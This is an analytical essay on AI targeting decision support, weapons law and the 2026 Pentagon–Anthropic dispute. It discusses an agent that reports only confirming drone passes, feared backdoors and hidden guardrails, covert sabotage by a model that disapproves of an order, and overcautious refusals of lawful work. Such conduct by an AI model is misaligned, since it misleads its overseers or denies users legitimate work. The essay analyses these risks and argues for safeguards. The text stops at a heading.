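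Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional account of an AI-enabled attack, is a useful example for deciding which tasks a system may perform. In it, an army's algorithms scan satellite images of a town and flag twelve sites with unusual activity. One is a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. The software could handle these sites in several ways, each leaving less for an officer to decide than the last.

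| What the software does | What the officer still decides |
|---|---|
| Shows the twelve sites on a map | Which sites to examine, and whether any is a target |
| Ranks the sites | Whether to follow the ranking, and whether any site is a target |
| Recommends one site, with approval as the default | Whether to accept it or look for another |
| Also drafts the legal justification for striking it | Whether the argument is sound |
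| Also redirects a drone to confirm its suggestion | Whether to believe evidence that the software gathered |
| Strikes unless the officer objects in time | Whether to stop the attack |

Even the map affects the decision, since the officer won't see a site that the algorithms missed. Ranking has a larger effect when time is short. If the officer can study only three of the twelve sites, the ranking in practice determines which nine nobody examines. Checking a few randomly chosen low-ranked sites would give the officer some idea of what the ranking gets wrong.

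When the system recommends a single site, the officer no longer compares sites and only looks for a reason to reject that one. The default also makes approval easier than refusal. Human staffs often bring commanders one preferred option too, and we usually still regard the choice as the commander's. But a staff normally includes people, such as a lawyer, who didn't write the recommendation and can object to it.

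Letting the software draft the legal justification weakens that protection. A lawyer who writes the justification from scratch has to ask who uses the community centre, but one who is given a fluent draft may only check that its conclusion follows from the facts in it, which the same software selected. Having the software also draft the case against the strike would help, although both drafts could omit the same fact.

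An agent that redirects sensors also controls which evidence the officer receives. Suppose a military site looks military on 80% of drone passes and a civilian site does so on 10%, and the officer initially thinks the community centre is equally likely to be military or civilian. If it looks military on one pass, the probability that it is military rises to 89%. Now suppose the agent sends the drone up to five times, stops when a pass looks military, and reports only that pass. If errors on different passes are independent, the agent will report a civilian site as looking military 41% of the time. The probability that the centre is military is then only 71%, but an officer who doesn't know about the failed passes will still put it at 89%.

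This can happen even if the agent has no bad goal, because it may only be following an instruction to find confirmation. The solution is to show the officer every pass. The force should also limit how often the agent can redirect a drone, since a drone confirming one suspicion can't watch for civilians elsewhere.

The system that fires unless vetoed is the only one that attacks when the officer does nothing. Suppose it handles 300 targets a day and the officer fails to respond to 5% of them, perhaps because a connection drops. It would then carry out 15 strikes that nobody had reviewed, whereas a system that needed approval would not carry them out. It is therefore an autonomous weapon, even though a person supervises it.

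An attack can go ahead without the officer only at this last step, but the officer has lost much of the choice before then. If the system recommends a single site, the officer may stop comparing sites, and an agent that controls the sensors can determine what the officer knows about that site. Blanchard and Bruun warn that decision support becomes a "de facto" autonomous weapon if operators passively approve whatever it recommends. They see this risk in Israel's Gospel, which is reportedly set up to move quickly from recommendation to attack. With the same screen, an officer could make a real decision or passively approve the recommendation, depending on their time, information and power to refuse.

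### The gap in the American rules

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, covers fully and semi-autonomous weapons. According to Rosen and Anderson-Samways, it does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or gives commanders ranked options. The directive would therefore clearly apply to the system that fires unless vetoed, but not to a separate program that only ranks the twelve sites. The same ranking software could be covered if it were part of a missile launcher but not if it ran on a headquarters computer.

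Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe an analyst who picks a target from a system's ranked list and asks the system for ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for new options that use only forces already in the area. The system suggests a munition with a larger blast radius and produces a new estimate of civilian harm, and the commander and a lawyer weigh that harm against the risk of the target escaping. People make every formal decision, but one system produces the ranking, the options and the harm estimate.

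The directive's definitions were still in dispute in 2026. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that they need an update because no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has revised them since, but it is preparing to use more such weapons. In December, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* on plans for a new command that Hegseth had proposed two months before the memo.

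### Whether the software needs a legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to review whether new weapons, means and methods of warfare would be unlawful to use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it reviews weapons under its own policy. Autonomous weapons clearly need such a review, but Blanchard and Bruun find it less clear whether decision support does, especially when it is one software component of a larger system.

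The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has argued that both main kinds of decision support need review. It classes software integrated into a weapon platform as a means of warfare, and software that influences how forces use weapons as a method of warfare. Review would therefore cover a ranked list of targets, and probably the map of detections.

The second category may be too broad, because an ordinary paper map also influences how a crew uses its gun. A more workable test would be whether the software affects which people or places a force attacks. The reviewers would also have to examine the procedure around the software, since a ranked list that may be lawful when staff have time to check each entry could lead to unlawful attacks when they don't. They would need to repeat the review after major changes, such as a new language model.

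### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. According to the Indian news site ThePrint, the draft under discussion in March 2026 proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control" over systems that "identify, select and engage" targets without human intervention.

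In November 2026, a conference of the CCW's 128 parties failed to agree to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons. Campaigners counted 98 countries that supported such rules or were open to negotiating them (Jurist, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026), but the CCW makes decisions by consensus. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons.

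*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how delegates began the week with a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 and weakened it during the final night. By about two in the morning, they planned instead to negotiate an "instrument" and decide its legal force later. Russia still objected, and by 3:30 the word "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared. A group of experts will now draft the text in 2027 and 2028. The conference's Swiss president called this a significant step forward, but Løvold thinks countries that are serious about binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere.

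Even a strong treaty based on the March draft would probably have done little to restrict decision-support systems. ICRC (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to objectives that are military by nature, such as tanks. Neither rule would have applied to Lavender's lists of people if someone approved each attack. A military might even avoid such a treaty by adding an approval button to an autonomous weapon and calling it a decision-support system.

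Another UN process does cover this software. Under General Assembly resolution 80/58, governments and other groups held informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for the meeting, called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions" until governments adopt safeguards. The phrase would surely cover a recommendation that an officer simply accepts, but it is less clear whether it would cover a map of detections that the officer checks against other intelligence. Because the exchanges were informal, they could not create binding rules, but they could influence later negotiations.

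### Britain's Digital Targeting Web

Britain is developing an AI-enabled targeting and command system called the Digital Targeting Web. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, gives a hypothetical example in which a navy ship detects drones approaching an island base but fails to destroy them all. Data on the threat goes automatically to a headquarters, where human "deciders" confirm it. The Ministry of Defence has said the system will quickly assess potential targets and help people prioritise their decisions.

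The UK government's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* puts more emphasis on automation. One of its design principles is "Assume automation; prove trust", which calls for machine-speed operations with explainable outputs and audit trails that nobody can alter. It also calls for "policy-as-code", rules that the software enforces automatically. This would work well for expiry dates and no-strike lists, but badly for the legal duty to avoid excessive civilian harm, which requires a judgment about each attack.

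These descriptions are consistent if the software moves data automatically and people choose the targets. They don't establish how much of the choice will remain with those people, because the software could give them anything from a map to a single recommendation. Britain clearly wants faster targeting. In a 2025 exercise in Estonia, according to Human Rights Watch, British forces tried a prototype called Project ASGARD that was supposed to cut targeting time from hours or days to minutes. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), by the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends delegating authority differently to allow faster operations while keeping robust legal and ethical safeguards.

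In November, Overton (2026) raised concerns in *Autonomous military targeting* about human control and civilian casualties under the British plans, and about the ministry's failure to record civilian harm. Without such records, a ministry doesn't know how often its strikes harm civilians, so it can't tell whether it is safe to give the software more tasks.

### New rules or existing law

Blanchard and Bruun set out three options for governments: bring decision support into the talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process for it, or take no specific approach. Each country faces a similar choice about its own rules.

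Extending weapons rules to decision-support systems would build on years of work on human control. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to do this by updating Directive 3000.09 to require legal reviews of these systems, logs that people can read, and a careful human review of every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle.

At roughly the pace of the Iran campaign, it seems a force could follow this rule without losing the advantage of speed. If it considers 300 targets a day and gives each one four ten-minute reviews, the work takes 200 hours, or 25 people on eight-hour shifts. That is only slightly more people than the cell in the Army's exercises had. At the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, kept up around the clock, the same reviews would need 2,000 people.

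More seriously, weapons rules fit decision support poorly. The CCW talks have mostly avoided distinguishing between technologies, and some definitions of an autonomous weapon include landmines. Talks this broad could overlook problems specific to AI, such as bad training data. They could also become unmanageable if they had to cover every use of decision support, including supply planning.

Separate rules could address those problems directly and draw on experience with AI in healthcare and law enforcement. Human Rights Watch similarly argues that different uses need different responses, and wants governments to start with the uses that most endanger civilians. But a new process would need time and expertise, and its rules could conflict with weapons rules when systems such as Patriot can change category.

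Existing law applies to an attack regardless of which software helped to plan it, and it requires all feasible precautions to protect civilians. Human Rights Watch argues that a force that creates time pressure by choosing a fast AI system can't use that pressure as an excuse for skipping precautions. This seems right, since otherwise a force could weaken its legal duties by buying faster software. However, the law doesn't specify when target data expires, which tools may transmit orders or what records to keep. Blanchard and Bruun say it is also unsettled how far commanders may rely on AI outputs in their legal assessments.

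A combination of these approaches is probably best, with rules based on what the software can do rather than what its maker calls it. A system that can attack without further human action should come under weapons rules. Software that ranks targets or drafts justifications needs more specific rules on data, independent checks and records than existing law provides. National policy is the more promising place to start, because a government can change its own directives without Russia's consent.

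## Who may set and change the limits

A rule that software may rank targets but not approve them is binding only if someone has the authority to impose it. Authority here means the recognised power to decide, to set limits, or to change or stop a system. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disputed, in public and in court, who had this authority over Claude. The dispute was confusing partly because it concerned several powers, and someone can hold one without the others.

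### Four powers over a targeting system

| Power | Who mainly holds it in the United States | What others can do |
|---|---|---|
| To decide on a strike | The commander, under the president and the defence secretary | Congress and the courts seldom intervene in single strikes |
| To set the system's limits | The Pentagon, through directives and contracts | Congress can pass laws, courts can enforce them, and a supplier can refuse to sell for some uses |
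| To alter the model | The supplier, which trains it | The Pentagon can test a new version and decline to install it |
| To stop the system | Commanders and the Pentagon | Congress can withdraw the money, and a supplier can stop providing new versions |

Control over a model can also give a supplier power over how the military uses it. A supplier that trains a model to refuse a task has set a limit on the system. If the supplier could switch the model off during an operation, it might prevent a strike that a commander had ordered. A contract term is weaker than either of these controls, because the software still runs if a user breaks the contract.

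### The dispute over Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The fullest public account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued in August. Anthropic gave military users looser rules than it gave ordinary customers, allowing them to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

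In autumn 2025 the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, its AI platform for unclassified work, and told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two exclusions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law doesn't address. Neither exclusion covered software that helps a person choose targets, so Anthropic's terms would probably have allowed most of what Maven's users did with Claude in Iran.

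On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would label the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the supply-chain label implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while using the Defense Production Act implied the company was essential to it.

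Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation was dated March 3. On March 4 Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him about the latest contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here."

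Hegseth had acted under two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26. On April 8 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declined to suspend the other designation. The Associated Press' *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* (2026) reports that the court accepted that Anthropic would "likely suffer some degree of irreparable harm". But the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court was unwilling to manage how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict".

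The final decisions went the same way. On August 27 Lin ruled that the first designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors were all unlawful. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The Pentagon could therefore bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it, but Lin's ruling against the wider ban remained in effect, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

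By then the Pentagon had nearly finished replacing Claude, and a supplier has much less influence over a customer that can easily replace it. Michael said in September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers, and that Maven's had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He added that Maven's users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. These are the impressions of an official with a stake in the dispute, and they don't show whether the new models make fewer mistakes. He also admitted that relying on a single model had been an error, whatever happened with Anthropic.

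### Why the courts disagreed

The two laws define a supply-chain risk differently.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
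| Which court heard the challenge | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, the only court that may review such an action |
| Result | Lin struck down the designation | The court upheld the designation |

Congress passed the first law after becoming concerned in 2010 about attacks on military networks. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Lin held that Anthropic did not meet the definition. She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps, and the record did not show which less drastic measures the Pentagon had considered.

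The second law dates from 2018. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk that this law covers. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and these had already stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. ABC News reports that, in her view, the law's definition does not cover a supplier that is open about its restrictions and enforces them honestly.

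The wording gives each side some support. "Any person" is clearly broader than "an adversary", so the law can apply to an American company. But "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that starts with sabotage and malicious functions, which suggests that Congress had hidden or hostile acts in mind. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words indicate that it meant to address different threats.

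The courts also disagreed about free speech, which the difference in wording can't explain. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, while the D.C. Circuit's majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. The majority relied on the order of events, as a long extract from the opinion in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) shows. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, but the Pentagon still gave it a contract and took action only when the talks failed.

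This is a good explanation of why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but a much worse one of why Hegseth told contractors to end all business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Lin considered that order, along with a memo in which the Pentagon complained that Anthropic had behaved in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. The courts may have reached different conclusions about the government's motives partly because they were judging different acts.

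The September ruling may not last. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

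### The sabotage claim and the sworn evidence

The government's reasons for the first designation came from a four-page memo that Michael wrote on March 2. In it, he warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

Anthropic answered with sworn evidence that the government did not rebut. Once Anthropic delivers a model to the Pentagon or its contractor, the company can't access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users type. The model stays the same until someone replaces it, and the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model before anyone uses it in operations. The military version includes a monitor that scores the risk of each prompt, but the monitor can't intervene and Anthropic can't read the scores.

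This is strong evidence against a remote kill switch. By August the government had backed away from the claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

The worry that a model could have behaviour hidden in it before delivery is harder to dismiss, because the audits in *AuditBench* often failed to find such behaviour. The government told Lin that it feared "undisclosed guardrails" reflecting the company's private morality, according to Lawfare. Its lawyers also argued in July that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*.

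But this is just as true of the models that replaced Claude. To single out Anthropic, the government needed a reason to think the company was more likely than its competitors to tamper with a model, and the reason it gave was a loss of trust after their public argument. That seems like weak evidence. Anthropic stated its objections openly, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A company planning secret sabotage would have done better to sign the contract and say nothing.

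The D.C. Circuit was more concerned that Claude might openly refuse to work. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). This could happen even without a kill switch, because refusals can come from a model's training.

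Safeguards designed for the public can get in the way of legitimate government work. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US public health agency that was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to fix the problem. The incident is much weaker evidence about the military version, which had different safeguards. The Pentagon could have measured that version's refusals by running it on old cases.

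The courts also interpreted an Anthropic executive's inquiry differently. The executive had asked a military software company about the use of Claude in an operation abroad. The D.C. Circuit treated this as a dispute that left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Lin noted that the record doesn't show what the executive was worried about, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the use.

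Michael's best evidence was probably his account of a meeting in December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders told him the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either exclusion. If so, Anthropic would have come close to having a say in particular strikes. A fixed exclusion is different because commanders know in advance what they can't use the software for and can plan around it. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. A sensible contract would still rule out exceptions that depend on a phone call during a battle.

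### Whether a company may refuse a lawful use

The Pentagon has an argument that doesn't depend on sabotage:

1. People who answer to voters should decide how a country uses force.
2. Elected governments answer to voters, and companies do not.
3. A company that forbids a lawful military use of its product takes part of that decision for itself.
4. Companies therefore should not forbid lawful military uses.

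The first two premises are hard to dispute. The D.C. Circuit's majority made a similar point when it wrote that the president and the defence secretary must "determine how best to balance the competing risks" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

The third premise is true only in some circumstances. If the Pentagon can buy a similar model elsewhere, Anthropic's refusal determines only what Anthropic sells. Hegseth told Amodei that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. The premise was stronger in February, when the Pentagon was planning a war and depended on one model, than in September, when it had several.

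A supplier that agrees to all lawful uses relies heavily on its customer's lawyers. The executive branch makes the first judgment about what is lawful, and courts seldom review secret operations. Some of the relevant limits, such as Directive 3000.09, are the Pentagon's own policies, which it can rewrite.

Anthropic's argument about autonomous weapons starts from what it knows about its product:

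1. Anthropic knows from training and testing Claude where the model tends to fail.
2. Claude is not reliable enough to use force without a person's approval.
3. Its failures could kill soldiers and civilians.
4. A maker may refuse to sell a product for a use in which it expects dangerous failures.
5. Anthropic may therefore refuse to sell Claude for fully autonomous weapons.

We accept the fourth premise for other products. A crane manufacturer can refuse to supply a crane for lifting people, even if the law allows that use. The first premise is only partly right, because although Anthropic knows the model, the Pentagon knows the operations, and Anthropic can't see how soldiers use Claude. The second could stop being true as models improve. A better exclusion would include the test results that would end it, so that a judgment about the reliability of current models doesn't become a permanent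 rule about war.

This argument is weaker for the ban on mass surveillance, which rests mainly on a moral view and a belief that the law is out of date. Amodei did warn that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which is a problem of reliability, but a model that was extremely good at surveillance would presumably worry Anthropic more than an unreliable one. A company has no special expertise in moral questions or in whether the law is out of date, so the democratic objection is stronger here, even for people who share Anthropic's view.

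The two arguments are compatible in most cases, because a government can decide what its forces do while a company decides what it sells. Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but objects to a supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses" of software on which a mission depends (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). The remaining dispute is whether the government may do more than buy from someone else. A ban on a contractor's unrelated business with Anthropic seems unlikely to make any targeting system more reliable.

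### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

The four companies started with similar contracts, each signed in July 2025 and worth up to $200 million, to build prototypes for the Pentagon. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. All four contracts cover tools for purposes from "warfighting" to logistics and provide for the companies and the Pentagon to share information with each other. So the companies were helping to design military tools as well as selling finished models.

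AI companies responded differently in 2026 when the Pentagon demanded permission for all lawful uses. xAI accepted without asking for exclusions. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the action against Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the contract allows all lawful purposes, but the military will not use the models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Information reported in April 2026 that Google's agreement allows any lawful government purpose. Under that agreement, the parties do not intend the system to be used for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to veto lawful operations.

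These terms restrict less than Anthropic's, though they sound similar. Anthropic's exclusion would have applied even where the Pentagon's rules allowed an autonomous weapon, whereas OpenAI's applies only where those rules already require human control. OpenAI says a later policy change wouldn't loosen its contract, because the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, but those rules did not ban autonomous weapons. Google's statement of intent is probably weaker still, because without a veto Google can do little if it disagrees about what counts as appropriate oversight.

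OpenAI may have kept more technical control than Anthropic had. It says that it runs its models in the cloud and retains discretion over its own safety software, with cleared staff involved. Amodei called this safety layer "safety theater" in a memo to employees. If it works as OpenAI describes, OpenAI can interrupt its model more directly than Anthropic could, yet the Pentagon labelled only Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This suggests that the Pentagon cared less about whether a company had the technical means to stop a model than about whether it claimed the right to do so.

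### Whether the model should refuse an order

Developers can also build limits into the model itself. Soldiers must normally obey orders, but they must refuse ones that are clearly illegal. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that developers should give AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, a similar limit. In high-stakes settings such as government, these agents would be loyal to their users only within the law. They would refuse to violate core parts of constitutional and criminal law, whoever gave the order.

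They worry about the alternative, an "AI henchman", which is an agent that will break the law for its user. A leader who wants to commit a serious crime has always needed other people's help, and some of them may refuse. Suppose a commander wants to list every man in a village as a fighter. Today an analyst, a planner and a lawyer would probably all handle the file, and any of them could object. If software does most of their work and obeys every instruction, the commander may not need anyone's cooperation.

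People who favour strict obedience have several good replies. Commanders need to know that their tools will work, particularly in battle. A court can punish an officer for a wrong decision but can't punish a model. If the supplier wrote the rules for refusing, it would regain the influence that the Pentagon spent 2026 trying to remove. An enemy might learn to trigger refusals, for instance by painting hospital symbols on its weapons stores.

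A model's refusals would also often be mistaken. Suppose a model receives 1,000 orders, ten of which are unlawful, and it refuses 80% of the unlawful ones and 5% of the lawful ones. It will refuse 8 unlawful orders and about 50 lawful ones, so only about 14% of its refusals will be correct. If refusals are final, about 50 lawful orders would not be carried out. If a lawyer instead spends ten minutes reviewing each refusal, the reviews would take less than ten hours in total. It therefore seems much better for the model to refer merely doubtful orders to someone independent of the commander than to block them.

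A harder problem is that an order's legality can depend on facts the model can't see. Suppose a commander tells a model to prepare a strike on a building that the files list as a weapons store. The army that used it has left, and displaced families moved in last week. The commander has read a report about this, but the model doesn't have permission to search the system that holds it. The model has no reason to refuse the order, even though it is plainly illegal.

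Conversely, the model may refuse because its map shows a hospital, when a secret report it cannot access shows that the patients left months ago and fighters now launch rockets from the roof. A hospital can lose its legal protection in this way, though normally only after a warning. Access to more records would help the model in both cases, but it would also widen the system's scope. A model with narrow permissions is safer in most respects, but it has less information about what people are asking it to do.

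Refusal therefore makes most sense for orders that are illegal on their face. If an officer tells a model to invent a second source, or to delete a clinic from the no-strike list so that a strike can pass the check, no secret report is likely to make the order lawful. In other cases the model could name the missing fact, such as who is in the building, ask whether anyone has checked it, and record the officer's answer. A commander willing to lie could still go ahead, but the record would be evidence of the lie.

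A model should be open about whatever it does. If it disapproved of an order and quietly drafted a bad plan, it would be committing the kind of sabotage Michael warned about in the memo, and its users couldn't tell whether it was objecting or malfunctioning.

The September ruling could discourage suppliers from building in even this limited kind of refusal, because the majority treated restrictions inside a model as a possible supply-chain risk. A model that refuses only unlawful orders would in principle meet the Pentagon's demand for access for lawful purposes, but the two sides could still disagree about which orders are unlawful. The best solution is probably for the government to write the refusal rules itself and require every supplier to follow them, so that commanders know the rules in advance and no company can change them alone.

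### Bills in Congress and the talks with China

Congress could settle much of this by setting limits in law. Unlike a contract, a law would bind the Pentagon whichever company supplied the model. Legislators also answer to voters, so a law would meet the main objection to Anthropic's exclusions.

Some members of Congress have tried to set limits by law. In 2023 Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill to deny federal money to any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. In March 2026, during the dispute, Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would restrict the Pentagon's use of AI for autonomous killing, mass surveillance of Americans and nuclear launch. Anthropic wanted to exclude the first two of these uses. Like Anthropic's terms, a rule about autonomous killing would leave decision support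 largely unrestricted, because a person authorises each strike, even if they spend little time on the decision.

A country may hesitate to limit its own forces if it thinks its rivals won't do the same. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

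The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US and Chinese leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. By contrast, when Xi met President Biden in Lima in November 2024, the White House published a statement saying that both leaders affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

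An unwritten promise can be useful if it leads to further talks or makes a later violation embarrassing. But without a text, nobody can say which decisions Bessent's version covers or what "involved" requires. An officer who approves 300 targets in an hour and one who spends a day investigating a single target are both involved in every decision. The two countries would also have difficulty checking on each other, because a weapon that waits for an officer's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't.

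## When a human approval counts as a decision

An officer who clicks "approve" without reading the file has authorised a strike but hardly made a decision about it. The laws of war list what an attacker must establish before striking, and that list is a good starting point for judging whether an approval was a real decision. They don't define a "human in the loop" or set a minimum time for an approval.

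### What an attacker must check

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Queguiner relies mainly on this article in a review of the precautions that attackers must take.

If it is doubtful whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 requires the attacker to treat that person as one. If it is doubtful whether a normally civilian building, such as a house or a school, is serving a military purpose, Article 52 requires the attacker to presume that it is not.

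Article 57 forbids an attack, even on a military target, if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Lawyers call this comparison the proportionality judgement. The attacker must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive, so these duties continue after someone has approved the strike.

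None of these articles gives a percentage for "doubt" or a number of minutes for "feasible". A related weapons treaty, which Human Rights Watch cites, defines feasible precautions as those that are practically possible given all the circumstances at the time. Algeria's declaration on joining Protocol I, reproduced by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, refers to "the information and means available at the time". If means count, better software could make the duty more demanding. An army that can compare a new satellite image with an old file in seconds would have trouble explaining why it didn't, even if other armies lack that ability.

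### Which countries the treaty binds

According to the encyclopedia entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified the treaty by June 2025, including Britain, Russia and Ukraine. The United States and Iran signed in 1977 but never ratified, and Israel has not signed. The treaty therefore binds both sides of the war in Ukraine, but none of the three countries that began fighting in Iran in February 2026.

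The Reagan administration decided against ratifying the treaty in 1986 after a review of several problems, according to the ILA American Branch (2016), a society of international lawyers. It was particularly concerned that the treaty might give some non-state armed groups the same privileges as regular soldiers, and its decision had little to do with checking targets.

Countries outside the treaty still have similar duties under customary law, which comes from what states generally do and accept as binding. The ICRC's online casebook says the customary rules on the conduct of hostilities parallel the treaty's and cover wars against armed groups as well as wars between states. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual, revised in 2023, tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates they are military. Countries outside the treaty may dispute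 the details, but they can't easily claim to have no duty to verify a target.

### What decision support does to these duties

Human Rights Watch argues that the law assumes a decision-maker has the training, information, time and procedures to exercise judgment, and that AI can undermine each of these. It also argues that a force can't use time pressure it created as an excuse. That argument draws on a 2025 article by Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo, two specialists in the law of war, about the legal problems that decision support creates throughout the targeting cycle.

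The duty to verify is harder to meet when the officer sees only the software's conclusions. Human Rights Watch says such an officer applies the law to a representation of the situation that they cannot test. A high score beside a man's name might be based on data from a phone he sold last year, and the officer could not tell this from the screen.

The rule on doubt has a similar problem. An analyst might write that a man is "possibly a courier, according to one source". If software turns that report into the label "militant", the officer may never see how weak the evidence in the original report was, and so can't give the man the benefit of the doubt.

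Proportionality is different because better information can't settle it. Software can estimate how many people are in a building, perhaps better than a tired analyst can. But how many deaths would be excessive depends on what the strike would achieve, and reasonable commanders can disagree about that. Human Rights Watch worries that armies will gradually accept probabilities in place of these judgments, weakening protection for civilians.

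On an opposing legal view, the rules on precautions require a particular analysis but don't require a human to carry it out, so software that did the whole analysis well could satisfy the law. This may be right about some future system, but it doesn't help much with today's decision-support software. A program that rates how likely a man is to be a fighter doesn't account for the danger to his neighbours, so if the officer doesn't consider it either, nobody has done the required analysis.

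### Why a human in the loop may not have control

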